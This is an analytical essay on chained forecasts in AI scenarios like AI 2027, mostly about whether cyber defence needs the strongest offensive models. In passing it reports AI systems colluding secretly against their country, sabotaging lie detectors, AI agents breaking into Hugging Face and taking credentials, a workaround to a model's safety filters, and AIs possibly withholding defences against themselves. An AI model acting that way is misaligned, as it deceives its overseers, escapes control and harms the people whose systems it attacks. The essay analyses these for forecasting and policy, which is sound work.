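For this to work, the detectors would have to be very accurate. Suppose a detector wrongly accuses an honest person 1% of the time, at random, and each government has 30 officials take the test every day. On about one day in four, a government that was keeping its word would have at least one official accused of lying. A detector that was 99% reliable with honest people might therefore cause more crises than it prevented.

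Both sides would also have to trust the lie detector. The AI Futures Project considers this in a note to the slowdown ending, after DeepCent-2, the Chinese company's AI, has secretly admitted to the American AI that it cares nothing for China. In principle, the White House could warn the Chinese leaders and use a lie detector to prove its sincerity. But China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AI systems, and Chinese AI systems might sabotage their own detector to make the Americans look like liars. So the link from detectors to a treaty is weak in the published story, though it was very strong in the war game. The two countries still sign a treaty in the story, because their AI systems agree to design a new AI to enforce it and chips that can run only that AI.

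The coup is different because the president could test his own people's loyalty without agreeing with China on whose lie detector to use. He only had to trust the machine himself. Adding reliable lie detectors to the slowdown ending might therefore change a great deal inside each country but little between them. An author who asked only whether the treaty would survive could easily miss a civil conflict.

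All this comes from a single game, which can show that a chain of events is conceivable but not how much each event affects the likelihood of the next. To estimate that, Kokotajlo's team would have had to play the same situation several times with the detectors and several times without. The president might have left his staff alone in some of those games.

### The winner of the 2028 election

Very little in the slowdown ending depends on who wins the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo tells people not to read too much into the winner. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, the two countries agree on their treaty in July, and they are already replacing their chips by the time of the vote. The oversight committee has given both parties equal access to its AI. In March, all the candidates were promising to support people who lost their jobs, win the race with China and stay safe. A different winner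 would inherit the same treaty and probably keep much the same policies.

The Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control the AI systems, while the Vice President defends the unelected committee. This disagreement matters because, a few years later, the people who control the AIs are more powerful than any tycoon. The election could therefore change who holds that power, even if it has no effect on peace or prosperity.

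The forecast that the Vice President will win could easily be wrong, because it depends on the treaty. He trails badly in March, but his polls rise sharply with news of the treaty, and by September he leads by five points. If the treaty talks had failed, he would quite possibly have lost, and the forecast of his win would have been another error in the cascade. A false premise about an earlier event can therefore make a later forecast wrong, even when little else depends on the event it predicts.

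The election result has little effect on the rest of the story, mainly because the biggest decisions come before the vote. If AI progressed more slowly, they would come after it. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China, followed by a cautious decade of making AI systems safe and spreading their power widely. The president elected in 2028 would have to negotiate that deal or keep to it, so the rest of this scenario may well depend on the election result.

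The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that careful forecasts place much of the probability of transformative AI in the 2029–2033 presidential term, and that a concerned president could easily slow development and force companies to take safety measures. It predicts that the real choice will come in the primaries, because every candidate will probably sound cautious about AI in the general election.

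One commenter replies that AI is hardly among voters' main concerns, and that successful politicians have learned to ignore groups who think their own issue matters most. If all the likely winners would treat AI the same way, the election result would matter little whenever superintelligence arrives. But another commenter's survey of the candidates suggests they would treat it differently. It describes Vance as a committed accelerationist who tends to dismiss safety concerns, whereas Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed halting the construction of data centres. Campaign positions are poor evidence of what a president would do in a crisis, but these two candidates' positions are far enough apart that a link strength of zero is unlikely.

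The same commenter quotes market odds of 22% for Vance and 13% for Ocasio-Cortez, so the forecast that Vance will win is probably wrong even though he is the favourite. That mistake would change little in *AI 2027*. In a scenario where the decisive negotiations begin in 2029, the authors would need to work out what a different president would do.

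## Does cyber defence need the models that are best at attack?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), argued that the skills that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it invaluable to defenders.

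It is a short step from there to the claim that cyber defence needs the models with the greatest offensive capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit flaws in software and networks. In a scenario about AI this can easily be a load-bearing premise, because a government that believes it may limit access to the best models very differently from one that doesn't. The claim combines four premises:

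- Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes the same skill as finding it in order to exploit it.
- The strongest models find flaws that weaker ones miss.
- Attackers will soon have comparable models.
- Defenders fix the flaws they find before attackers use them.

A forecaster shouldn't estimate these separately and multiply the results, because the last two are linked. The sooner attackers have comparable models, the less time defenders have to fix the flaws they've found.

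### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software. An attacker then builds an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, while a defender writes a patch, a correction to the code. The best argument that they need the same skill is that defenders can use exploits too, to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives another example. Two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which ones to fix.

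Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that's right, the model that is best at attack will often also be good at writing patches and at defensive work that has little to do with code. For example, Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

The objection is that finding flaws is only one part of defence. Defenders also have to check each reported flaw, write the patch, persuade people to install it, watch the network for intruders and clean up after them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks to compare models' cyber skills, and only one of them was explicitly about defence. A model could lead that ranking without being the best at most of the work defenders do.

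### What the strongest models can do

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the mistake.

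By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to that month's update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

Anthropic sells access to its models, so tests by outsiders are more persuasive than its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to fully control. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's later results, in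 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, show a newer version of Mythos Preview completing all the steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

This simulated network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The test also begins after the attacker has got into the network, so it provides little evidence about which model a software company should use to check its own code.

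Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber benchmark scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. But most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI knew of none still hard enough to show which of the best models are better at finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

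The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's arrival, but also with much more spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. If a company switches to a better model and searches much harder at the same time, nobody can tell from the total how much the model contributed. The comparison between two versions of Firefox may have the same problem.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had reportedly run several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Those tools had evidently left few serious flaws undiscovered, though curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so there may have been few to find.

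### Tests with smaller models

A more direct test is to give smaller models the code in which Mythos Preview found its flaws. Stanislav Fort did this with eight small or cheap models in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can run because their trained parameters are public. He isolated the relevant code and asked each model to assess it. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had highlighted. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and another called that code secure.

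Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding flaws. His conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model suits AISLE's business, but he published the transcripts and added a result that counts against the small models. After a reader noticed that one of them still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, he ran six models on that code three times each. Five raised a false alarm at least once.

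*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that public discussion of the test often went well beyond Fort's claims. He hadn't shown that someone could find the same flaws by pointing a cheap model at a large program. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to that situation. Semgrep gave the whole file containing each flaw to five models, including Opus 4.6 and two it classed as open-source. Each model had eight tries per file with a simple prompt, and none found either flaw reliably. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. Most of the models did much better when Semgrep narrowed the search to the relevant function.

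Semgrep has an interest too. It makes software that scans code, and it recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious places before a model looks at them. Neither company tested Mythos Preview itself, so the tests can't show how often it would have found the same flaws under the same conditions.

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested models on whole files. He built a simple scanner that makes a model write a briefing on each file, look for flaws in the file and review its findings several times. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and raised a false alarm on the corrected version in only one of 18. Semgrep's models had mostly missed the same flaw in the same file, so the steps around the model make a difference. But AISLE already knew about the flaw when it built the scanner, whereas Anthropic didn't know about it when it searched FreeBSD.

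Three small open-weight models took part in both of Fort's tests. When he gave them only the relevant code, they found the FreeBSD flaw in all nine runs but raised false alarms on the corrected code in four out of nine. With the scanner and the whole file, they found the flaw in six out of nine runs and raised a false alarm on the corrected code in one out of nine. The scanner made their alarms much more reliable, but they missed the flaw more often, probably in part because they had far more code to read.

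Fort also ran the scanner over FreeBSD's whole kernel (the core of the operating system), about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. His team examined the top 30 or 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All the weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in model fees. But when he tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in the encryption software OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful.

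The strongest model doesn't find everything either. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a study of web software, reports that Claude found the most flaws, that the open-weight model MiniMax did about as well as Google's and OpenAI's models, and that all of them missed one flaw.

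*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) similarly concludes that smaller models can produce valuable findings if they have the right tools and context. Most research still uses the leading companies' models, though, and as late as November *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) called the evidence on open-weight models comparatively scarce. On the evidence so far, stronger models probably find some subtle flaws that weaker ones miss, but cheap models can find a great many serious flaws if they are set up well.

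### How soon attackers catch up

The best reason to expect attackers to have comparable models soon is that open-weight models are improving quickly. Developers can't monitor how people use these models or withdraw them after release, and anyone with the parameters can often make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus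 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

A gap of a few months matters because the best models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

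If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this inference because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved much faster than the earlier trend. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, supports the warning. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On this evidence, Uren (2026) was too early when he argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had closed the gap.

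But attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. They might trick a company's hosted model into helping them, or steal a better one, so defenders can't safely assume that every attacker is at least four months behind.

### How many flaws get fixed

Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can check, report and patch them. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse), and they had patched 75. It was still early, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) has figures for 2 November that cover flaws of every severity.

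| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after such a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. That figure is somewhat unfair to them, because the unchecked reports may include false alarms and some reports were only days old. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,862 checked reports, about two thirds of those flaws would still be unpatched. Thousands of other confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers as checked reports. Some were duplicates or flaws that the maintainers wouldn't fix, according to the definitions in Anthropic's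 *About this dashboard* (2026), but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Users also remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

Many of the maintainers are volunteers and were already getting large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, so a small project that gets ten such reports at once could be busy for months.

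Companies that fix their own code can move much faster, which is the best evidence that defenders can get ahead. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws it found. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the tool launched. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. A difference that large suggests that who fixes the flaws matters more than which model finds them, although the two groups of flaws may differ in severity and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked the 2,100 figure.

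### The model that Hugging Face used

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to analyse an attack by AI agents. The agents had broken into part of its systems over a weekend, taken credentials and moved from one group of servers to another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. The company didn't know at the time which model was behind it. Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had been involved, during a test.

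Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials listed in the log inside the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

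A defender used a model several months behind the leading ones to investigate an attack by a leading AI company's own agents. The model, GLM-5.2, was good enough and, unlike the stronger models, carried out the investigation. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safety filters on hosted models.

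The case has limits as evidence. Only Hugging Face has described how well the analysis went, and reading a log is easier than finding a subtle flaw in an operating system. The agents had also got in before the analysis began. If someone had asked a stronger model to look for weaknesses beforehand, it might have found the ones the agents used.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that cyber defence needs the models that are best at attack could mean that defenders need the best model in the world, that they need one about as good as the attackers', or that they mainly need to patch faster, which would make them safer even with an ordinary model. Which of these a particular defender needs depends on what is holding it back.

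Suppose a team of volunteers has 40 hours a month for security. Checking a report takes an hour, and fixing a real flaw takes another three. If half the reports are false alarms, each fix takes five hours including checks, so the team can fix eight flaws a month. If a better model reduces false alarms to one in ten, each fix takes about 4.1 hours and the team can fix nearly ten. Doubling the team's hours would let it fix 16 with the worse model.

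Now suppose a large company has 400 hours a month, enough to fix 80 flaws, but its current model finds only 20 real ones in its code. More staff would not increase the number of fixes, whereas a model that found 60 would triple it. A better model would therefore increase fixes much more for this company than for the volunteers.

For well-funded defenders, the evidence best supports the second version, that they need a model about as good as the attackers'. They have the staff to act on what it finds, and they are at risk from any flaw that an attacker's model could find and theirs can't. A better model than the attackers' would give them a head start, which would help if they patch quickly. But nobody has shown that they need the best model to stay safe, and curl's experience suggests that some would gain little from it. A model as good as the attackers' could also miss flaws that theirs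 finds. Semgrep found that Opus 4.6 and the Qwen model it tested often succeeded and failed on different code, so a company might do better with two good models than with the single best one.

For poorly funded defenders, faster patching clearly matters most. Open-source maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to deal with, and a model that finds more would mostly lengthen the queue. Small organisations that only use software can't fix other people's code, but they can install updates. AISI advises organisations worried about Mythos Preview to cover the basics of regular updates, access control and good logs.

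The best models can still help poorly funded defenders if somebody else runs them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save defenders time. Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in June, as announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August, it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, eligible security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block cyber work. That could help the next organisation in Hugging Face's position, but a project with two volunteers and no security professional would get more from the fund, provided the money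 pays for people to write patches.

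## What changes in a scenario if the cyber premise is false

A long scenario can rest on the premise that cyber defence needs the models that are best at attack. In it, the developers of those models give them to selected defenders first and withhold them from everyone else. Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and the government wants a say. Once it has a permanent say, it works most closely with the few companies it trusts, and with its support they come to dominate the industry.

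As a chained prediction, the story has one premise and three events. The probabilities are illustrative guesses.

| | Premise or event | Chance if the line above is true | Chance if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Cyber defence needs the models that are best at attack | – | – |
| A | Developers give selected defenders early access and withhold general release | 85% | 30% |
| G | The government gains a standing say in who gets access | 70% | 30% |
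| N | A few state-backed companies dominate | 60% | 30% |

The chances in the last column are well above zero because each event has other possible causes. For example, a developer might withhold a model because it is dangerous, and a few companies might dominate because nobody else can afford the chips.

### The story with the premise true, false and half true

If the premise is true, a hospital group using last year's model misses flaws that a criminal finds with a newer one, so a place on the developer's list of defenders is valuable. Organisations left off the list complain, and officials take over the list. These officials want developers to have guarded data centres and vetted staff, which small companies can't afford.

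Suppose the cyber premise is false, and a cheap model with a good scanner finds nearly all the flaws that matter. The hospital group then gains little from being on a list. The developer sells its best model to everyone, with filters that block attacks, and the government pays people to write and install patches. A few companies may still dominate, but for reasons unrelated to cyber defence.

The evidence on well-funded defenders best fits a half-true version of the premise, in which these defenders need a model about as good as the attackers'. Early access then matters only until attackers catch up, perhaps for a few months. The developer probably still starts with selected defenders (say, a 70% chance), but officials have less reason to build a permanent system around a temporary list. Suppose the chance that early access leads to a standing say for officials falls from 70% to 50%.

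| | D true | D half true | D false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access (A) | 85% | 70% | 30% |
| Government say (G) | 64% | 44% | 42% |
| Dominance (N) | 49.2% | 43.2% | 42.6% |
| All three events | 35.7% | 21.0% | 12.6% |

The premise changes the chance of early access by 55 percentage points but the chance of dominance by only 6.6, the product of the link strengths (0.55 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.066). An author who learns that the premise is false therefore has to rewrite the start of the scenario but has little reason to change the chance of dominance.

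If the premise is half true, early access is nearly as likely as if it were fully true, but dominance is only about as likely as if it were false. Averaging the true and false cases would put the government's say at 53% instead of 44%.

The premise can also be true without leading to early access. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on a long career in security to argue that defenders gain more than attackers from strong models, but only if access is wide. He expects thousands of security engineers, students and hobbyists to turn models into reliable defences, which they can't do without access. If he is right, the 85% is much too high, because it also assumes that general release would help attackers more than defenders.

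Saxe's main evidence is that AI hasn't produced a visible surge in successful attacks. He says attackers could already break into most networks, so a larger supply of unknown flaws doesn't help them much. This is a fair point about the past, but a surge could come later, as more attackers learn to use the models.

### Effects that skip the chain

The chain leaves out some ways the premise could directly affect the ending. If defenders depend on models that are also the best weapons, governments have a stronger reason to stop developers from publishing those models' parameters. A model that only a few defenders hold is more valuable to a thief. It also becomes harder to argue for a pause in AI development, because defenders would fall behind any attacker who ignored the pause.

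In this illustrative example, a theft makes dominance less likely because it creates another competitor. A pause also makes it less likely because it gives smaller companies time to catch up.

| Event | Chance if D is true | Chance if D is false | Its effect on the chance of dominance | How much D adds by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on open-weight models | 70% | 20% | +25 points | +12.5 points |
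| Theft of a leading model | 50% | 30% | −10 points | −2 points |
| A pause in development | 10% | 25% | −20 points | +3 points |

If these effects simply add up, they contribute 13.5 points on top of the chain's 6.6. The chance of dominance is then 62.7% if the premise is true and 42.6% if it is false, a gap three times as large as before. Most of the difference comes from open-weight policy, which doesn't appear in the original chain.

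The pause could matter more than its three points suggest, because a scenario's ending depends on more than who dominates. The endings of *AI 2027* split over whether to slow down. In a scenario like that, a premise that cuts the chance of a pause from 25% to 10% could change the ending even if the companies stay the same.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that governments will face intense pressure to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare. He thinks this would be bad for open-source AI and for people who want a pause, since nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead. He expects governments to control AI companies about as closely as uranium miners, but not to fully nationalise them.

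But Alexander's argument starts from a different premise, that AI is good at attack. A model can frighten a government even if ordinary models are good enough for defence. Limits on open-weight models might then be nearly as likely if the cyber premise is false as if it is true, and the largest number in the table would be much smaller. To test the premise, an author should therefore keep the models' offensive capability fixed and change only whether defenders need more than ordinary models.

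### Early access in 2026

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations in April 2026 fits the first link well. But on 9 June, less than three months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has many more filters.

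This division has outlasted the original restriction. When Anthropic upgraded both models in September, it again sold Fable to everyone and kept Mythos for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI also has different levels of access for GPT-6 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI released the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of verified clients, for work that includes writing exploits.

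Developers have given selected defenders special access without keeping the underlying model from everyone else for long. A scenario that treats early access as all or nothing would miss this outcome. It would also understate the access of small developers and researchers, who can use most of the model's abilities but not its full hacking ability.

### The government's say

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. A legal analysis published by Mondaq concludes that the order effectively gives the government a role in deciding who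 gets early access.

The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". That provision comes close to adopting the cyber premise. But the order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate checking and patching flaws, which would be useful even if the premise were false.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The administration said Anthropic had been reckless, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

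Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account. With the workaround, Fable 5 identified some software flaws and wrote a demonstration exploit for one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This helped the company's case, but it also slightly weakens the cyber premise, because a defender looking for those flaws wouldn't have needed the best model.

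The shutdown is poor evidence that the premise drives government policy, because for two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who, according to the premise, needed it. The partial reversal on 26 June fits the premise better. Fortune (2026) reported that the government cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, the safer version that the public had been using.

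The remaining controls ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) thought the episode showed the lack of a consistent regulatory framework.

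The government stepped in after Anthropic's limited release, which fits the chain of predictions, but it might have done so even sooner if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's warning about what the model could do. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington he "had created a cyber weapon". On that account, the model's offensive capability led to both the limited release and the government's involvement, and early access itself may have contributed little to that involvement.

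For OpenAI, the link ran in the opposite direction, with the government's say causing the early access. The administration asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI limited the model to customers the government had approved. An author who had started with OpenAI might have drawn the chain in that direction, and a mistake about the cyber premise would then spread differently.

The government's say may not be permanent either. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not disclose its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system, although the text was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

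The last link, from the government's say to a few dominant state-backed companies, remains untested. The June controls hurt a leading company, and OpenAI said that government approval of customers shouldn't become the long-term default. Approving a company's customers is very different from backing the company. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), by two Georgetown University researchers, argues that the federal government cut its own cyber agencies' resources and left AI companies to fill the gap. Companies could become dominant by filling that gap, with very little help from the state.

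Events in China are more direct evidence about open-weight models. The government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba then released its latest flagship model without its parameters, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of theirs, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is evidence that offensive capability leads to limits on open-weight models, but not that the cyber premise does. The developers were apparently trying to make their models worse at attack and better at defense. If they succeeded, the two abilities are easier to separate than the premise implies.

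### What AI 2027 assumes about attack and defence

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the assumptions about hacking that underlie *AI 2027*. Dean never states that defenders need the models that are best at attack, and some of his forecasts suggest that they don't.

Dean rates how well each company protects its model weights on a five-level scale adapted from RAND. A company at level three can reliably stop criminal syndicates and most insiders, while one at level five can stop the most capable states. He puts OpenBrain at level three in December 2026. China steals OpenBrain's weights early in 2027, and both OpenBrain and DeepCent, China's leading company, reach level five by the end of that year.

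DeepCent's AI is much weaker than OpenBrain's throughout the forecast. By December 2027, OpenBrain's best model can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals 200,000 hours, while DeepCent's can do half of those that would take the same team 4,000 hours. Yet in April 2027 DeepCent is already at security level four and OpenBrain is still at level three. China gets ahead on security by moving its researchers to a single guarded zone, dividing up what they know and cutting their computers off from outside networks, and in this part of the forecast that isolation protects secrets better than a superior model does.

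Having the better model matters more when the two countries sabotage each other's research. By December, American attacks slow China's AI progress by 40%, while Chinese attacks slow America's by only 5%. As attacks improve, friendly AI agents invent new defences and patch flaws. Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach a limit in 2028 at which defence has the advantage. He therefore assumes that AI helps defenders, but not that they need the best AI.

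If the cyber premise were false, the theft could still go ahead. OpenBrain has to control insiders and restrict the connections out of its data centres, and a bug-finding model can't do either. China would also still want the weights, mainly to speed up its own AI research. The sabotage figures would need more revision. If China could find most of its own flaws with a weaker model, the estimated 40% slowdown from sabotage would probably be too high, and China would be closer behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down.

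Dean's starting point looks reasonable so far. In December 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarizing a Financial Times report, said that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level three of RAND's scale, roughly where Dean expected OpenBrain to be. This makes theft by a state more plausible, but it doesn't show that demand from defenders would make theft more likely.

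### Buterin's objection

Most critics of *AI 2027* have disputed its dates. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote an essay that accepted the dates for the sake of argument but denied that humanity's defences had to fail. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted and answered the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and several other researchers joined the discussion.

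Buterin objects that the leading AI in the race ending becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet in the same story, people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors in people's buildings. He guesses that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A bioweapon could still kill a great many people, but an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

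Buterin makes a similar argument about software. An attacker who has the only superintelligent bug finder will find many flaws. But if everyone can use one, developers will find the flaws before they release their code, and eventually important systems will have almost none left. He supports this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend is weak evidence because he got it from an AI-generated survey. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario supposes.

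Buterin accepts much of the cyber premise, since the defenders he describes need very capable models, but he draws the opposite conclusion about access and wants such models to spread widely. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, so he worries about hostility to open-source AI and about the race to beat China.

Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier on this view, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story. He also agreed that a friendly superintelligence belonging to a rival company could block any particular method of attack. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, and he thought that if one did, it probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader,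 though he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that six months seems fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. The two are partly talking about different kinds of work. By Dean's figures, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster by August 2027, so six months at that speed equal more than twelve years of ordinary research. A defender that far behind might not recognise a new weapon. But installing air filters takes time however clever the AI is, and so does building the factories that the attacker needs before it can do without people.

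The scenario's dates support Davidson's view. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A rival six months behind would have its own superintelligence by June 2028, and about two years to prepare. A six-month lead could still be enough if the leader used it to buy up, merge with or sabotage the rival early on, as Kokotajlo expects.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised the more basic problem that people would depend on the best AI systems to invent their defences, and in the story those systems all belong to the same coalition. The systems could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor versions. He warned that adding companies might not help much, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

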